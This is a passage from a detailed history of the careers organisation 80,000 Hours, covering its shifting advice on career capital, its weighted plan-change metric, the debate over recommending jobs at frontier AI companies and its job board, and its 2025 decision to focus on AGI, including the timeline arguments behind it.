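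The argument therefore depends a lot on the discount rate, and the evidence for a high one was weak. That evidence probably came mainly from a survey of about 30 leaders in effective altruism. A year later the staff wrote that they should have been more sceptical of its results, especially on discount rates and the value of recent hires. They had given too little thought to how much time senior staff spend on recruiting and managing new people. They didn't think this changed their core advice, and the other two reasons don't depend on the survey.

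80,000 Hours first blamed the problem on people misunderstanding its views, though it admitted that the guide had overemphasized flexibility. It planned to publish a clarification in January 2018 and rewrite the guide's article later that year. Todd drafted two long articles but didn't have time to finish either, so the old advice stayed up for another year without a warning.

A reader complained about this on the EA Forum in late 2018. A newcomer who started with the career guide would be told to build broad, flexible skills, and would be unlikely to find the opposite advice in an annual report. The reader thought 80,000 Hours was entitled to change its mind, but should correct the page instead of blaming people for misunderstanding it. The career quiz was also out of date. It had recommended the British civil service to this reader whatever answers they gave, without asking whether they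 were British.

The staff apologised and added a note to the article. 80,000 Hours later said the criticism was right and the note should have gone up a year earlier. The site had hundreds of old pages and the equivalent of one full-time person for written content. The staff planned to add automatic warnings to old articles, and had taken the quiz down by 2020.

A harder problem, also raised in the complaint, was that if the recommendations change every few years, a person who spends five years training for one of them may find that 80,000 Hours no longer recommends it. People who had gone into consulting on its advice were already in this position. In 2019, a writer who was about to join the staff replied that related jobs would usually still be valuable, so someone preparing for AI policy work in government could move to a think tank.

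That reply has held up well for AI. Money and jobs in the field have grown enormously since 2017, and the people who specialised then were among the first to benefit. But specialising worked out well partly because the field boomed, which nobody could have counted on. Flexible skills were reasonable insurance for a reader who was less sure about AI.

In 2019 a series called "key ideas" replaced the guide as the main introduction to the site. The guide returned in 2023 in a second edition with a revised chapter on career capital. In that edition and a new series on skills, 80,000 Hours took a position between its two earlier ones, encouraging readers to learn both skills that employers value in general and skills needed to work on the most pressing problems.

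### How the metric favoured specialists

Todd had little time to fix old articles, partly because the organisation had stopped concentrating on beginners. The way it measured success gave it a strong reason to make that change.

At first 80,000 Hours counted all plan changes equally, so it could grow quickly by persuading many people to make small ones. To prevent this, it began weighting each change by its expected impact in October 2015 (80,000 Hours, 2016). By 2018 it rated plan changes 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and added up the points.

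Someone who pledged to give away a tenth of their income typically scored 1. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety could score 10. Becoming an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI could score 100, if 80,000 Hours had played a significant part.

The staff thought that even these weights undervalued the biggest changes, and proposed new ones. The table applies both sets of weights to the plan changes 80,000 Hours had recorded by the end of 2018:

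| Rating | Plan changes | Points, original weights | Points, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 | 1,390 |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,140 | 6,316 | 7,720 |

The official totals are slightly lower because the staff subtracted points for plans that failed and some people appear twice after an upgrade. About 1% of the plan changes accounted for almost half of the points under the original weights and almost two-thirds under the updated ones.

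With these weights, it made sense to look for a few exceptional people. The staff thought it was easier to produce one more change rated 100 than a hundred more rated 1. In February 2017 they stopped giving workshops and moved to one-on-one advice. About 3,000 people read the AI problem profile each month. The staff added an offer of help to the end of it and found one or two excellent candidates a month through the offer. They put off plans to turn the career guide into videos, and decided to focus on people aged 25 to 32 instead of 20 to 25.

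In September 2017 about 163,000 people visited the site, 225 applied for help from an adviser and 41 received it. The staff expected eight of them to make a change rated 10 or more within 18 months. By late 2018 the staff thought the career guide was too basic for many of the people they most wanted to reach, such as computer science graduates from leading universities who had already read about AI safety. They put much of their effort into the podcast, whose episodes often lasted two or three hours, and its subscribers rose from 4,000 to 15,000 that year.

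80,000 Hours also chose this strategy because it believed that its top problems needed a small number of people with rare skills. If that was right, a metric that rewarded finding them made sense. But the metric could not be used to test this belief, because a person usually earned 100 points by entering a priority path. If a path was less valuable than the staff thought, sending more people into it would still have looked like success.

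The ratings were also mostly guesses about the future. In 2017 the staff valued the largest plan change at $20 million in donations, which was 36% of their estimate for everything the organisation had achieved. Their 80% confidence interval for that change ran from $700,000 to $60 million. More of the people they counted were now training for research, so 40% of the year's changes rated 10 or more had started to have an impact, compared with 72% in 2016.

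In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed up some of the top cases and estimated that the 2018 review had overstated the organisation's impact by about a factor of two.

The narrower profile also discouraged readers who didn't fit it. The critic who had complained about the career capital page reported that many friends felt demoralised and hopeless after reading the site. The critic argued that most people who aim for very competitive jobs will end up following their back-up plans, and that 80,000 Hours offered almost no concrete help with those plans.

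The staff said they deeply regretted this, but had also heard from many people whom the site had motivated. They thought they had too few people to serve both audiences well, and that ordinary careers advice was available elsewhere. This is a fair defence of choosing a narrow audience, but a less convincing one of the website, which still looked like a guide for everyone and which local effective altruism groups were recommending to all their new members.

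### Correcting the impression that only AI mattered

By 2019 many readers thought 80,000 Hours cared about little except AI. That November, a writer on the EA Forum said it had "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety".

In early 2020, Brenton Mayer, who later became interim chief executive, ran an informal poll to see how accurate this impression was. He asked several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community what they thought 80,000 Hours believed, and then asked the staff what they believed. The community members overestimated how highly the staff valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist priorities, by a factor of two to five. For example, if the staff thought a job in AI safety was worth one and a half jobs in preventing pandemics, the community members would have guessed between three and seven and a half. They also overestimated the share of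 the community's work that the staff wanted to go to AI, by a factor of about two.

A poll of several people can't show what ordinary readers thought, but even these people, who followed the organisation closely, guessed very inaccurately. They had good reasons for their guess, since AI safety was the organisation's largest focus in 2017, its two AI careers came first in the 2018 list, and it had hired a specialist adviser for AI policy.

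The staff chose to make the correction gradually because they remembered how strongly people had reacted to the post on earning to give. They gave more attention to doubts about the focus on AI, especially in a podcast episode with Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher. They also published broader lists of problems and careers, which Wiblin promoted on Facebook and the EA Forum.

*Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (Koehler 2020), published on 3 August, suggested becoming a historian of large social changes, a research manager, a personal assistant, or a specialist in Russia or India. It also listed a few jobs related to AI, such as non-technical roles at leading AI labs.

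*Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths*, the summary for the EA Forum, said that information security might be as good as the priority paths for many people, but that the staff hadn't investigated it enough to be sure. Other careers on the list would typically do less good than a priority path for someone who could succeed equally well in either, but could still be the best choice for someone well suited to them.

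80,000 Hours may have overcorrected. In a July 2022 note, it wrote that its recent content was more likely to understate how important it considered AI. The staff still wanted people to work on other issues, but thought AI safety was probably the most pressing problem of the time.

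## Whether to recommend jobs at AI companies

Many of the AI safety jobs that 80,000 Hours recommended were at "frontier" companies, the ones building the most advanced AI. But 80,000 Hours feared that technology, and a skilled recruit might help the companies build it sooner.

### A verdict of "it's complicated"

80,000 Hours first asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities, meaning one that makes AI systems better at what they do. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours published their replies in full in *Anonymous advice*, which was online by May 2023. Four of the eleven advised avoiding such work by default, or at least being sceptical of it. Others thought that what people learned in a junior job at an AI company would more than make up for any harm.

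The first career review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, followed in June 2023 and concluded that the question is complicated. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote it, thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed reasonably inclined towards safety. In February 2024 he wrote on the EA Forum that working at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles".

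That spring several senior safety researchers left OpenAI. The company had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power, and reportedly never delivered it. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The public also learned that OpenAI had used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or disclosing that the agreements existed.

80,000 Hours decided in May to rewrite its advice on working at AI companies, and published the new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, in August 2024. Koehler (2024) announced it on the EA Forum and explained that the events of the past year had made the staff more concerned about these jobs. The table compares the new version with *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, which was online in May.

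| | May 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with high potential to reduce risk | "Many" | "Some" |
| Influence on the company's approach to safety | Listed as an advantage | Dropped from the list |
| First drawback listed | Jobs can be very hard to get | The work may speed up or contribute to extremely harmful AI |

80,000 Hours' verdict was still "it's complicated", and remained so in September 2026, but its advice was more cautious. It now treated influencing a company from inside as only a possible bonus, which "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

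### The case for joining

Safety researchers at a frontier company can study stronger models than they could elsewhere, with more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Someone writing the rules for releasing a model can talk to the engineers who will have to follow them. Good practices may also spread to other companies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on scaling up its models responsibly influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar policies within a year.

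Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, commented under Koehler's post that companies have to use safety research for it to matter, and that researchers learn from seeing it used in real products. Another commenter wanted researchers to keep their results from the companies, because work presented as safety research often makes AI more capable. Nanda replied that he could hardly think of any useful safety work that didn't make AI more capable. He gave the example of a model that doesn't deceive people, which is both safer and a better product. He would judge a project by how much it helps safety compared with how much it advances capabilities.

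The answer varies a lot between jobs, and 80,000 Hours gives different advice about each kind:

| Work | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Finding ways to make powerful models do what people intend | Often among the best jobs available |
| Security | Stopping thieves from copying a model | Probably good even at an irresponsible company |
| Policy | Writing release rules, or advising governments | Often useful, but the company is helping to write its own rules |
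| Capabilities | Training larger models | Avoid, unless you trust the company's leaders and structure |
| Business and support | Sales, marketing, recruitment | The same |

The last two rows cover the vast majority of jobs. A recruiter at a frontier company may never work on a model, but still helps the company grow.

### The case against

The main objection is that these companies may build something catastrophic, and that helping them move faster leaves less time to prevent it. One of the anonymous experts imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If humanity had only five years between the first AGI and disaster, researchers could solve half of the problem in that time, but they would need to have spent ten years solving the other half beforehand. Bringing AGI forward would leave less time for that earlier work.

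Another expert thought one person makes little difference to the pace of AI progress. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would expand the field by about 1/6,000. This probably understates the effect, because most of those authors weren't building the largest models. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours' podcast that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were advancing AI in the dangerous way. If there are 1,000 of them, one more adds six times as much as the expert estimated, and an exceptional researcher adds more. Mowshowitz thought people could reasonably take real safety jobs, but he called taking a capabilities job to gain career capital "indefensible and insane".

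80,000 Hours thinks it is a reasonable rule, with exceptions, not to do work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards powerful AI. One possible reason for an exception is that slower progress now could mean a more sudden jump later. If researchers paused while factories kept making chips, far more computing power would be available for the next breakthrough. OpenAI has used a similar argument for moving quickly, but 80,000 Hours noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had undermined that argument by pursuing huge investments in chips.

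A job can also change the person who takes it. One expert wouldn't be surprised if someone joined OpenAI to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risk was overblown without hearing an argument they would have accepted at the start. High pay makes leaving harder, especially when part of it is paid only after several years. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep savings and friends outside the company and to be ready to quit. A commenter under Koehler's post suggested giving away the extra salary, so that nobody could mistake liking the money for believing in the work. Another commenter thought readers would assume the warnings were meant for other people, and wanted the verdict to be "it's complicated, but err on the side of not joining".

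Safety staff may also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. An academic who had written a report with OpenAI's researchers said in 2025 that working with them had made the academic, and probably other people, trust the company more. The researchers had supported independent oversight in good faith. They did not know that OpenAI's leaders were at the same time preparing contracts that could take away the shares of employees who criticised the company after leaving.

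80,000 Hours no longer accepts the defence that someone else would do the job anyway, which MacAskill used in 2011 to defend petrochemical engineers. The 2024 review points out that a company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person would probably do more harm than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of good people. One reader replied that a safety-minded engineer might build the same system more carefully than the next candidate. That is possible only if a junior employee has some say in how the company builds it.

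### The job board

The advice mattered most on the job board, where readers could apply without seeing any of these arguments. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt (2024) complained that 80,000 Hours was listing an IT support job at OpenAI and a product manager's job at Anthropic. The board described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. Remmelt had emailed the staff nine months earlier, and they had removed one engineering job. After the public complaint, they removed a job writing prompts for Anthropic's models. They also restored the career review links that they had accidentally deleted from the companies' listings.

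On 3 July 2024, Raemon (2024) made a much larger request in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. Raemon cited OpenAI's broken promise on computing power, its secret agreements, and a former board member's account of Altman misleading the board. Raemon thought some people might still do good at OpenAI, but they would need to understand its politics and keep their own judgement under pressure, which a public job board can't select for.

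Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. He had also lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise preventing catastrophe, and in the previous month had cut the board's OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. He kept the security jobs because even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and the world is safer if it succeeds. He thought safety researchers could do important work even if they had little power in the company.

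Raemon called the case for security jobs reasonable, but asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI was using the word "safety" for show. Barnes mostly trusted the company's descriptions of its teams. He said he might stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or weakened its stated safety goals. Naming a test was useful, but this one is easy to pass, because a team can publish good papers and have no effect on what the company releases. OpenAI had also just broken a public promise to a safety team, so its description of the next safety team was weak evidence.

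A commenter named Elizabeth asked who would need the job board to find these jobs, since anyone good enough for OpenAI's safety team has heard of OpenAI. Jeff Kaufman agreed, and concluded that the listings did little good or harm. But Elizabeth thought they could persuade people who were hesitating, because readers would assume that 80,000 Hours approved. Her objection that good candidates already know about OpenAI is hard to answer, because it applies even if the jobs are valuable. It applies less to security jobs, where a good candidate might never have thought of working in AI.

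Barnes kept the listings but changed the label on them twice. In July he added that 80,000 Hours did not necessarily recommend other jobs at OpenAI. In August he replaced "recommend" with "post" for the listed jobs, warned of "concerns about doing harm", and mentioned OpenAI's treatment of employees. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had wanted the label to compare OpenAI to a tobacco company. He said that 80,000 Hours was in effect a rating agency and had to be willing to publish bad ratings. He also said that people had already suffered from trusting what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried.

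80,000 Hours acknowledged in 2025 that people working at AI companies can do a lot of accidental harm. But critics complained again that July, when it launched its YouTube channel with a video about how AI might cause human extinction. The academic who had worked with OpenAI followed the video's links to the job board and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The career review was much harder to find. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller claimed that the board still advertised jobs advancing AI capabilities.

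Barnes asked Miller which jobs he meant, because 80,000 Hours had a policy of not listing capabilities jobs at frontier companies. Miller named none, and argued instead that nobody can control superintelligent AI, so all safety work at these companies is for show. Barnes added that the job board would not list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else. This was a big change from February 2024, when Hilton defended listing jobs outside safety.

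### Bengio's call to leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. Digital Journal's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that can improve itself. He described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

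Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, quoted this description in an open letter on 8 October. Bengio (2026) told researchers who truly prioritise safety that it was time to leave the frontier companies. He thought safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with getting the next model ready to sell. He admitted that he had ignored warnings about his own research for years because he loved the work. He also granted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack.

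Bengio has an interest in the matter, because he invited these researchers to join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. But his invitation also offers them another place to work, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. 80,000 Hours has interviewed Bengio about his plans on its podcast and lists LawZero's openings on its job board.

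80,000 Hours was already addressing the same employees before his letter. *What should you do next?*, a page accompanying its video about OpenAI, tells them that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon" and offers them advice. It gives three examples of people who used such influence. Some current employees got OpenAI to clarify its political activities and make commitments about them. Jade Leung left to join the British government's AI Security Institute, where she is now chief technology officer. Daniel Kokotajlo left and helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could go wrong. The page doesn't say that everyone should leave.

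Part of the difference is that 80,000 Hours advises individuals, while Bengio was writing to a whole group. If one safety researcher resigns, the company may just hire someone less worried, but if most resign together, it may struggle to replace them or to reassure governments and customers.

### Evidence that would help

80,000 Hours could survey the people it has helped into AI companies to find out how many still work on safety, how many have moved to capabilities, and how their views have changed. This would test the worry about loyalties if the survey included people who had left, although respondents may not notice that their own judgement has shifted. Raemon warned that silence from former OpenAI staff proves little, since many had probably signed agreements not to criticise the company.

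The companies could show how much computing power their safety teams receive and how often those teams have delayed or stopped a release. A record of costly delays would support the case for joining, while more broken promises would support Bengio's position.

A survey could also show whether readers take a listing on the job board as an endorsement. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped develop 80,000 Hours' scoring method, said he would think better of the board's approach if fewer than 10% of visitors did. In an earlier Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% said that they hadn't known the board mixed high-impact jobs with jobs for building career capital, and that this mattered. The voters were not a random sample, and the question was different, but the result suggests that many people don't read the explanations.

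The effect of a mass departure is harder to predict. The closest precedent is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive and most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. The threat worked, and he was back within days, but many safety researchers later stopped trusting him.

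## The 2025 decision to focus on AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours' chief executive announced on the EA Forum that the organisation would now concentrate on AGI (Bowerman, 2025). AI had topped its problem list for almost nine years, but staff had kept writing about pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming and careers in general.

### What 80,000 Hours announced

In the post *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the organisation promised to put its "proactive effort" towards helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. Its old articles and podcast episodes would stay online, though staff might promote those on other subjects less. The organisation would do "little to no investigation" into careers unrelated to AI, and it told readers not to expect new articles on other topics for the foreseeable future.

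Staff would decide whether work still fit the focus on AGI by asking how much it helped AI go better, not how much it was about AI. An article on how AI could help someone make a biological weapon would qualify. General career advice might qualify too, if it helped people who went on to work on AI. The organisation also kept its plan to publish the career guide as a book, because the text was nearly ready and a publisher had signed up.

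80,000 Hours held that its values hadn't changed. "No — not at all," it wrote in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version for its own website. It still wanted to do the most good it could, with no prior commitment to any one problem, and it still ranked AI first. It also said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

For the first time, the whole organisation would work on one problem. Until then, some programmes had focused on AI more than others. The advisers already favoured people interested in AI, for example, while the podcast covered many subjects. The staff also wanted to work faster, automate more and hire more writers. They acknowledged that other problems would get less attention, and invited people to start new projects to fill the gap, such as a careers service for nuclear security. They called the decision a bet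 that might not pay off.

### The argument and its premises

The post gave its reasons briefly. Set out as premises, they are:

1. AGI may come soon, plausibly by 2030.
2. It carries serious risks, and few people work on reducing them.
3. People can still influence how it goes, because laws and norms are not yet settled.
4. 80,000 Hours can help more people do this work.

These four premises support doing more about AI, but dropping research on everything else requires a fifth premise, that 80,000 Hours will do more good by concentrating its effort than by dividing it. The staff's reason was that they wanted to cover AI safety well first, and had too few writers and researchers even for that. This is marginal thinking applied to their own time. Adding a global health job to the job board takes little time away from AI, but writing an article on global health takes time that could go to writing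 one on AI.

The premises don't all depend on the date. The table shows what would happen to each of them if AGI arrived in about 2045.

| Premise | If AGI came in about 2045 |
|---|---|
| AGI may come soon | False |
| The risks are serious and few people work on them | Still true today, though the field would have time to grow |
| Laws and norms are not yet settled | Probably true for longer, so less urgent |
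| 80,000 Hours can help more people do this work | Still true, and they could train for longer first |
| Concentrating does more good than dividing the effort | Much weaker, because the staff could cover other problems and still have time for AI |

80,000 Hours (2025) made part of this argument itself in a June 2025 newsletter on why AGI might take longer. It wrote that people would still need to work on the risks now even if AGI were a few decades away, because the problems might take a lot of work to solve. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, when most people thought AGI was much further off. The need to start early is a good reason for that ranking but a weaker reason to stop studying other careers.

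A delay of only five years, from 2030 to 2035, would change much less. All the premises would still hold, but the best advice to an individual might not. Someone who started a six-year doctorate in machine learning in autumn 2025 would finish in 2031. They would have spent the crucial years as a student if AGI arrived in 2030, but would have four years to use their training if it arrived in 2035.

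### The case for AGI by 2030

Bowerman cited sources for the first premise rather than trying to prove it in the post. They were forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, work by the research group Epoch AI on what might limit AI's growth, the views of people inside AI companies, and a review of the arguments by someone who was about to join 80,000 Hours.

David Mathers, a commenter, objected strongly to the use of Metaculus. Its question had "AGI" in the title, but an AI could meet the conditions by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of this involved work that takes days or weeks, which AI was bad at. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy, and said he had used it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, the staff used Google DeepMind's definition, under which an AGI performs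 at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Todd made the fuller case in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he published the same month and updated in October 2026. He describes four ways companies have improved their models.

The first is to train bigger models. The computing power used for training has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit about three times as effective each year, so effective computing power has grown about twelvefold a year. If that continued, a company could train a model in about 2028 with 300,000 times the effective computing power of GPT-4. GPT-4 had about 300,000 times as much as GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs.

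Companies also train models to reason. They give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions. By late 2024 OpenAI's o1, which had this extra training, got 70% right, about the same as people with doctorates in the subjects.

Models can also think for longer, which improves their answers. Companies turn them into agents by giving them tools and a memory, so they can carry out tasks with many steps. In these tasks, a small gain in reliability makes a big difference. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. This helps explain why AI can seem useless at a task for years and then suddenly become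 good at it.

Todd singles out 2030 because he doubts companies can keep increasing their inputs this fast for much longer. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, so further growth will soon require new factories. Those factories need machines that only one company, ASML, can build. From 2029, world chip production might grow by only 20% a year. If the chips also became 30% more efficient each year, available computing power would grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), instead of at least tripling, as it has recently. Electricity and trained researchers may also run short.

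Todd therefore expects that either AI becomes good enough by about 2028 to 2032 to pay for its own growth and do much of the research, or progress slows. This is a good argument that AGI is more likely to arrive in the next few years than in any later period of the same length. But it doesn't show that AGI is likely to arrive in those years. Todd bases that claim on extending current trends.

He also gives the case against. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, but most jobs involve long, vague tasks where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good. The June newsletter contrasted diagnosing an illness, which AI could already do, with guiding a patient through six months of treatment. Speeding up the easy part of a job may also achieve less than people expect. If a programmer spends half her time coding and AI makes that half ten times faster, she gets only about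 1.8 times as much done (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)).

### Why it happened in 2025

The organisation had only recently become able to make such a decision. In 2023 its chief executive, Howie Lempel, was running the British arm of Effective Ventures after the FTX collapse, and Brenton Mayer stood in for him. In October Lempel decided not to return, and Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours later wrote that the long wait had made it harder to plan ambitiously.

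Bowerman had long wanted to reduce existential risk and had already worked on AI policy for 80,000 Hours. Chana Messinger, who joined the staff shortly before the announcement, said that the organisation had been discussing the change for more than a year, so the discussion went back to about the time Bowerman became chief executive. Many of the staff already thought AI was their most important problem and probably needed little persuading, though another leader might have moved more slowly.

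80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025, twelve days after announcing its focus on AGI, and expected to have more legal, financial and reputational independence. Independence probably made it easier to commit to one problem, but it can't have been essential, because the announcement came before the split.

The announcement also came at a time of unusual excitement about AI. 80,000 Hours traces the wave of forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025 that AGI would arrive soon to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said "as soon as 10 years" the previous autumn, now said AGI was probably three to five years away. Both men have an interest in making their technology sound powerful, but they also saw the results before people outside their companies did.

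### A separate brand

In the comments under Bowerman's post, many people who agreed that AI was urgent still didn't want 80,000 Hours to change. Harnes asked whether it had considered setting up a separate brand for AI careers and leaving the original as a more neutral adviser. The most popular comment, by Rockwell, asked for the same thing. Rockwell thought no new project could quickly replace a trusted careers service that covered many problems and had been built over thirteen years.

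Koehler, who ran the website, answered that setting up a new organisation would take a lot of work and the staff felt short of time. They were still considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but she leaned slightly against it. She thought a site that claimed to tell people what they needed to know for a high-impact career had to feature AI prominently. When another commenter asked whether someone could take over the rest of the work, Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation had no separate part to hand over.

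One commenter, Jakob Lohmar, argued that effective altruism needs an organisation that gives career advice across all problems, and that 80,000 Hours should fill this role because it was the best candidate. Another commenter, Jason, replied that the same reasoning works for AI, because the movement also needs excellent advice on AI careers right now and 80,000 Hours was the best candidate to provide that too. The choice then depends on which gap other people can fill more easily.

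Another group could learn to write good advice on careers in global health, and Probably Good, a smaller careers service, was already writing it. But 80,000 Hours had more than 560,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024, and nobody could build an audience that large in a year or two.

### The way into effective altruism

Many people discover effective altruism through global health or animal welfare and start to worry about AI later. Harnes and others feared that a site about AI would put these newcomers off. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, more than named anything else. A commenter who worked on AI full time cited an earlier survey in which about 30% of effective altruists said they wouldn't have joined if the movement hadn't focused on their favourite cause.

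Romain Barbe said he found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good, and thinks he would have skipped a website about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, gave the largest share of one year's donations to AI, and managed the French translation of the career guide. If many people are like him, narrowing the site could eventually reduce the number of people working on AI.

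Messinger said she was worried about this loss but thought the change was worth it. Bowerman replied that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Koehler hoped to attract new readers, such as older people who respond to urgency, but accepted that the audience might shrink. She thought the organisation could still do more good overall, because some careers have so much more impact than others. In answer to Barbe's question, she said the staff would test different presentations of the site on users.

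Noah Birnbaum, who ran an effective altruism group at the University of Chicago, expected to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. He and the other organisers had already felt uncomfortable presenting it as a service for every kind of career when it leaned so heavily towards AI. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, saw this as a point in favour of the change. He thought that if the advisers had strong views about where their advice should lead, they should be open about them.

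The Centre for Effective Altruism said it would keep promoting the movement's general principles without choosing one cause. But its chief executive, Zach Robinson, didn't think the Centre was the right place for a careers service at the time, and hoped that Probably Good would take on much of the work. So 80,000 Hours left a gap, at least at first.

### Consultation

Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, praised the staff for acting on their beliefs, announcing the change publicly and answering comments. But he found it odd that a small group had made a decision that could shift the whole movement, especially as he thought most effective altruists didn't see AGI as by far the top issue. He also felt the announcement read as if 80,000 Hours had already answered effective altruism's central question of how to do the most good.

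Another critic wrote that the organisation was in effect saying "the analysis is done". Koehler answered that organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. She is right that a charity can't constantly reopen every question. But readers had come to 80,000 Hours partly for help comparing the possible goals, and it now planned to do much less of the research behind that comparison.

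Nick Laing, another commenter, was more upset by the tone. He thought the post barely acknowledged that it would hurt people who worked on global health and animal welfare. Bowerman said he was sorry and wished he had done more to prevent this. Koehler, who had reviewed the post before publication, wished she had done more to show how much thought the staff had given to the downsides.

80,000 Hours could easily have given university groups and other careers services a few months' notice before changing its strategy, though it didn't need the movement's permission. The staff had been discussing the change for more than a year, so they had time to give notice even if AGI was only five years away.

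### Longtermism and stopping AI

The commenter who worked on AI full time also objected on moral grounds. He argued that ranking existential risk above everything else requires longtermism, and perhaps a "fanatical" form of it, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a nearly certain smaller one. He thought an organisation with a general audience should give some weight to causes that don't depend on longtermism. Koehler replied that the risks from AGI were large enough to come first without fanaticism, though putting them first might require some concern for future people. How much they disagree depends mostly on the size of the risk, since a 10% risk would be worth worrying about without fanaticism.

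Other critics thought 80,000 Hours was too optimistic. Geoffrey Miller saw no credible way for AGI to go well, and wanted the organisation to campaign to stop it. Koehler answered that working out how to pause or slow AI would count as helping AGI go well, so it fitted the new strategy. But she was less pessimistic than Miller about the outcome, and had more doubts that the whole world could be persuaded to give up such a profitable technology.

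### If progress stalls

Harnes also asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI turned out to be impressive but not transformative. Koehler agreed that its reputation might suffer. She said the staff would tell readers how uncertain the timing was, and that a slower arrival would be worse for the organisation but better for the world. Siebe Rozendal, another commenter, said people tend to forget how much credit 80,000 Hours would earn if it was right.

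He has a point, but the two outcomes are not quite symmetrical. If AGI doesn't arrive, readers will still have decades of ordinary careers to plan, and 80,000 Hours will need their trust more than it does now.

untanglerfish, a commenter on the Forum, suggested a way to limit the damage. 80,000 Hours could commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if certain things happened, for example if investment in AI fell below a stated amount or if models failed a stated test by 2030. The announcement already contained a weaker promise. The staff planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but they also set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course. Another commenter asked when they would choose these signs, whether they would publish them, and how likely they thought it was that the decision was wrong. Neither commenter got an answer from the staff in the thread.

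The request was reasonable, and meeting it would have had little downside. Investment in AI has risen sharply since then, so a condition based on falling investment would not have come close to forcing a change. Published conditions would also make it harder for the staff to explain away bad news later.

### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

80,000 Hours kept the phrase "AGI by 2030" in the website version of the announcement until January 2026, then replaced it with "within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it still thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, but now considered it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. It gave neither period more than a 50% chance, which would fit, for example, a 25% chance by 2030 and a 35% chance in the following five years.

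The strategy stayed the same, which makes sense because its premises hold almost as well for 2035 as for 2030. Critics who attack only the 2030 date therefore do not address most of the argument.

80,000 Hours made the edit at an awkward moment. Many people had pushed back their AGI forecasts during 2025, as agents proved unreliable and GPT-5 disappointed the public. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed agents as "slop" and thought they needed another decade. In December he tried new ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalled that everything changed as he finished researching a video about why forecasts had lengthened, which he called perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

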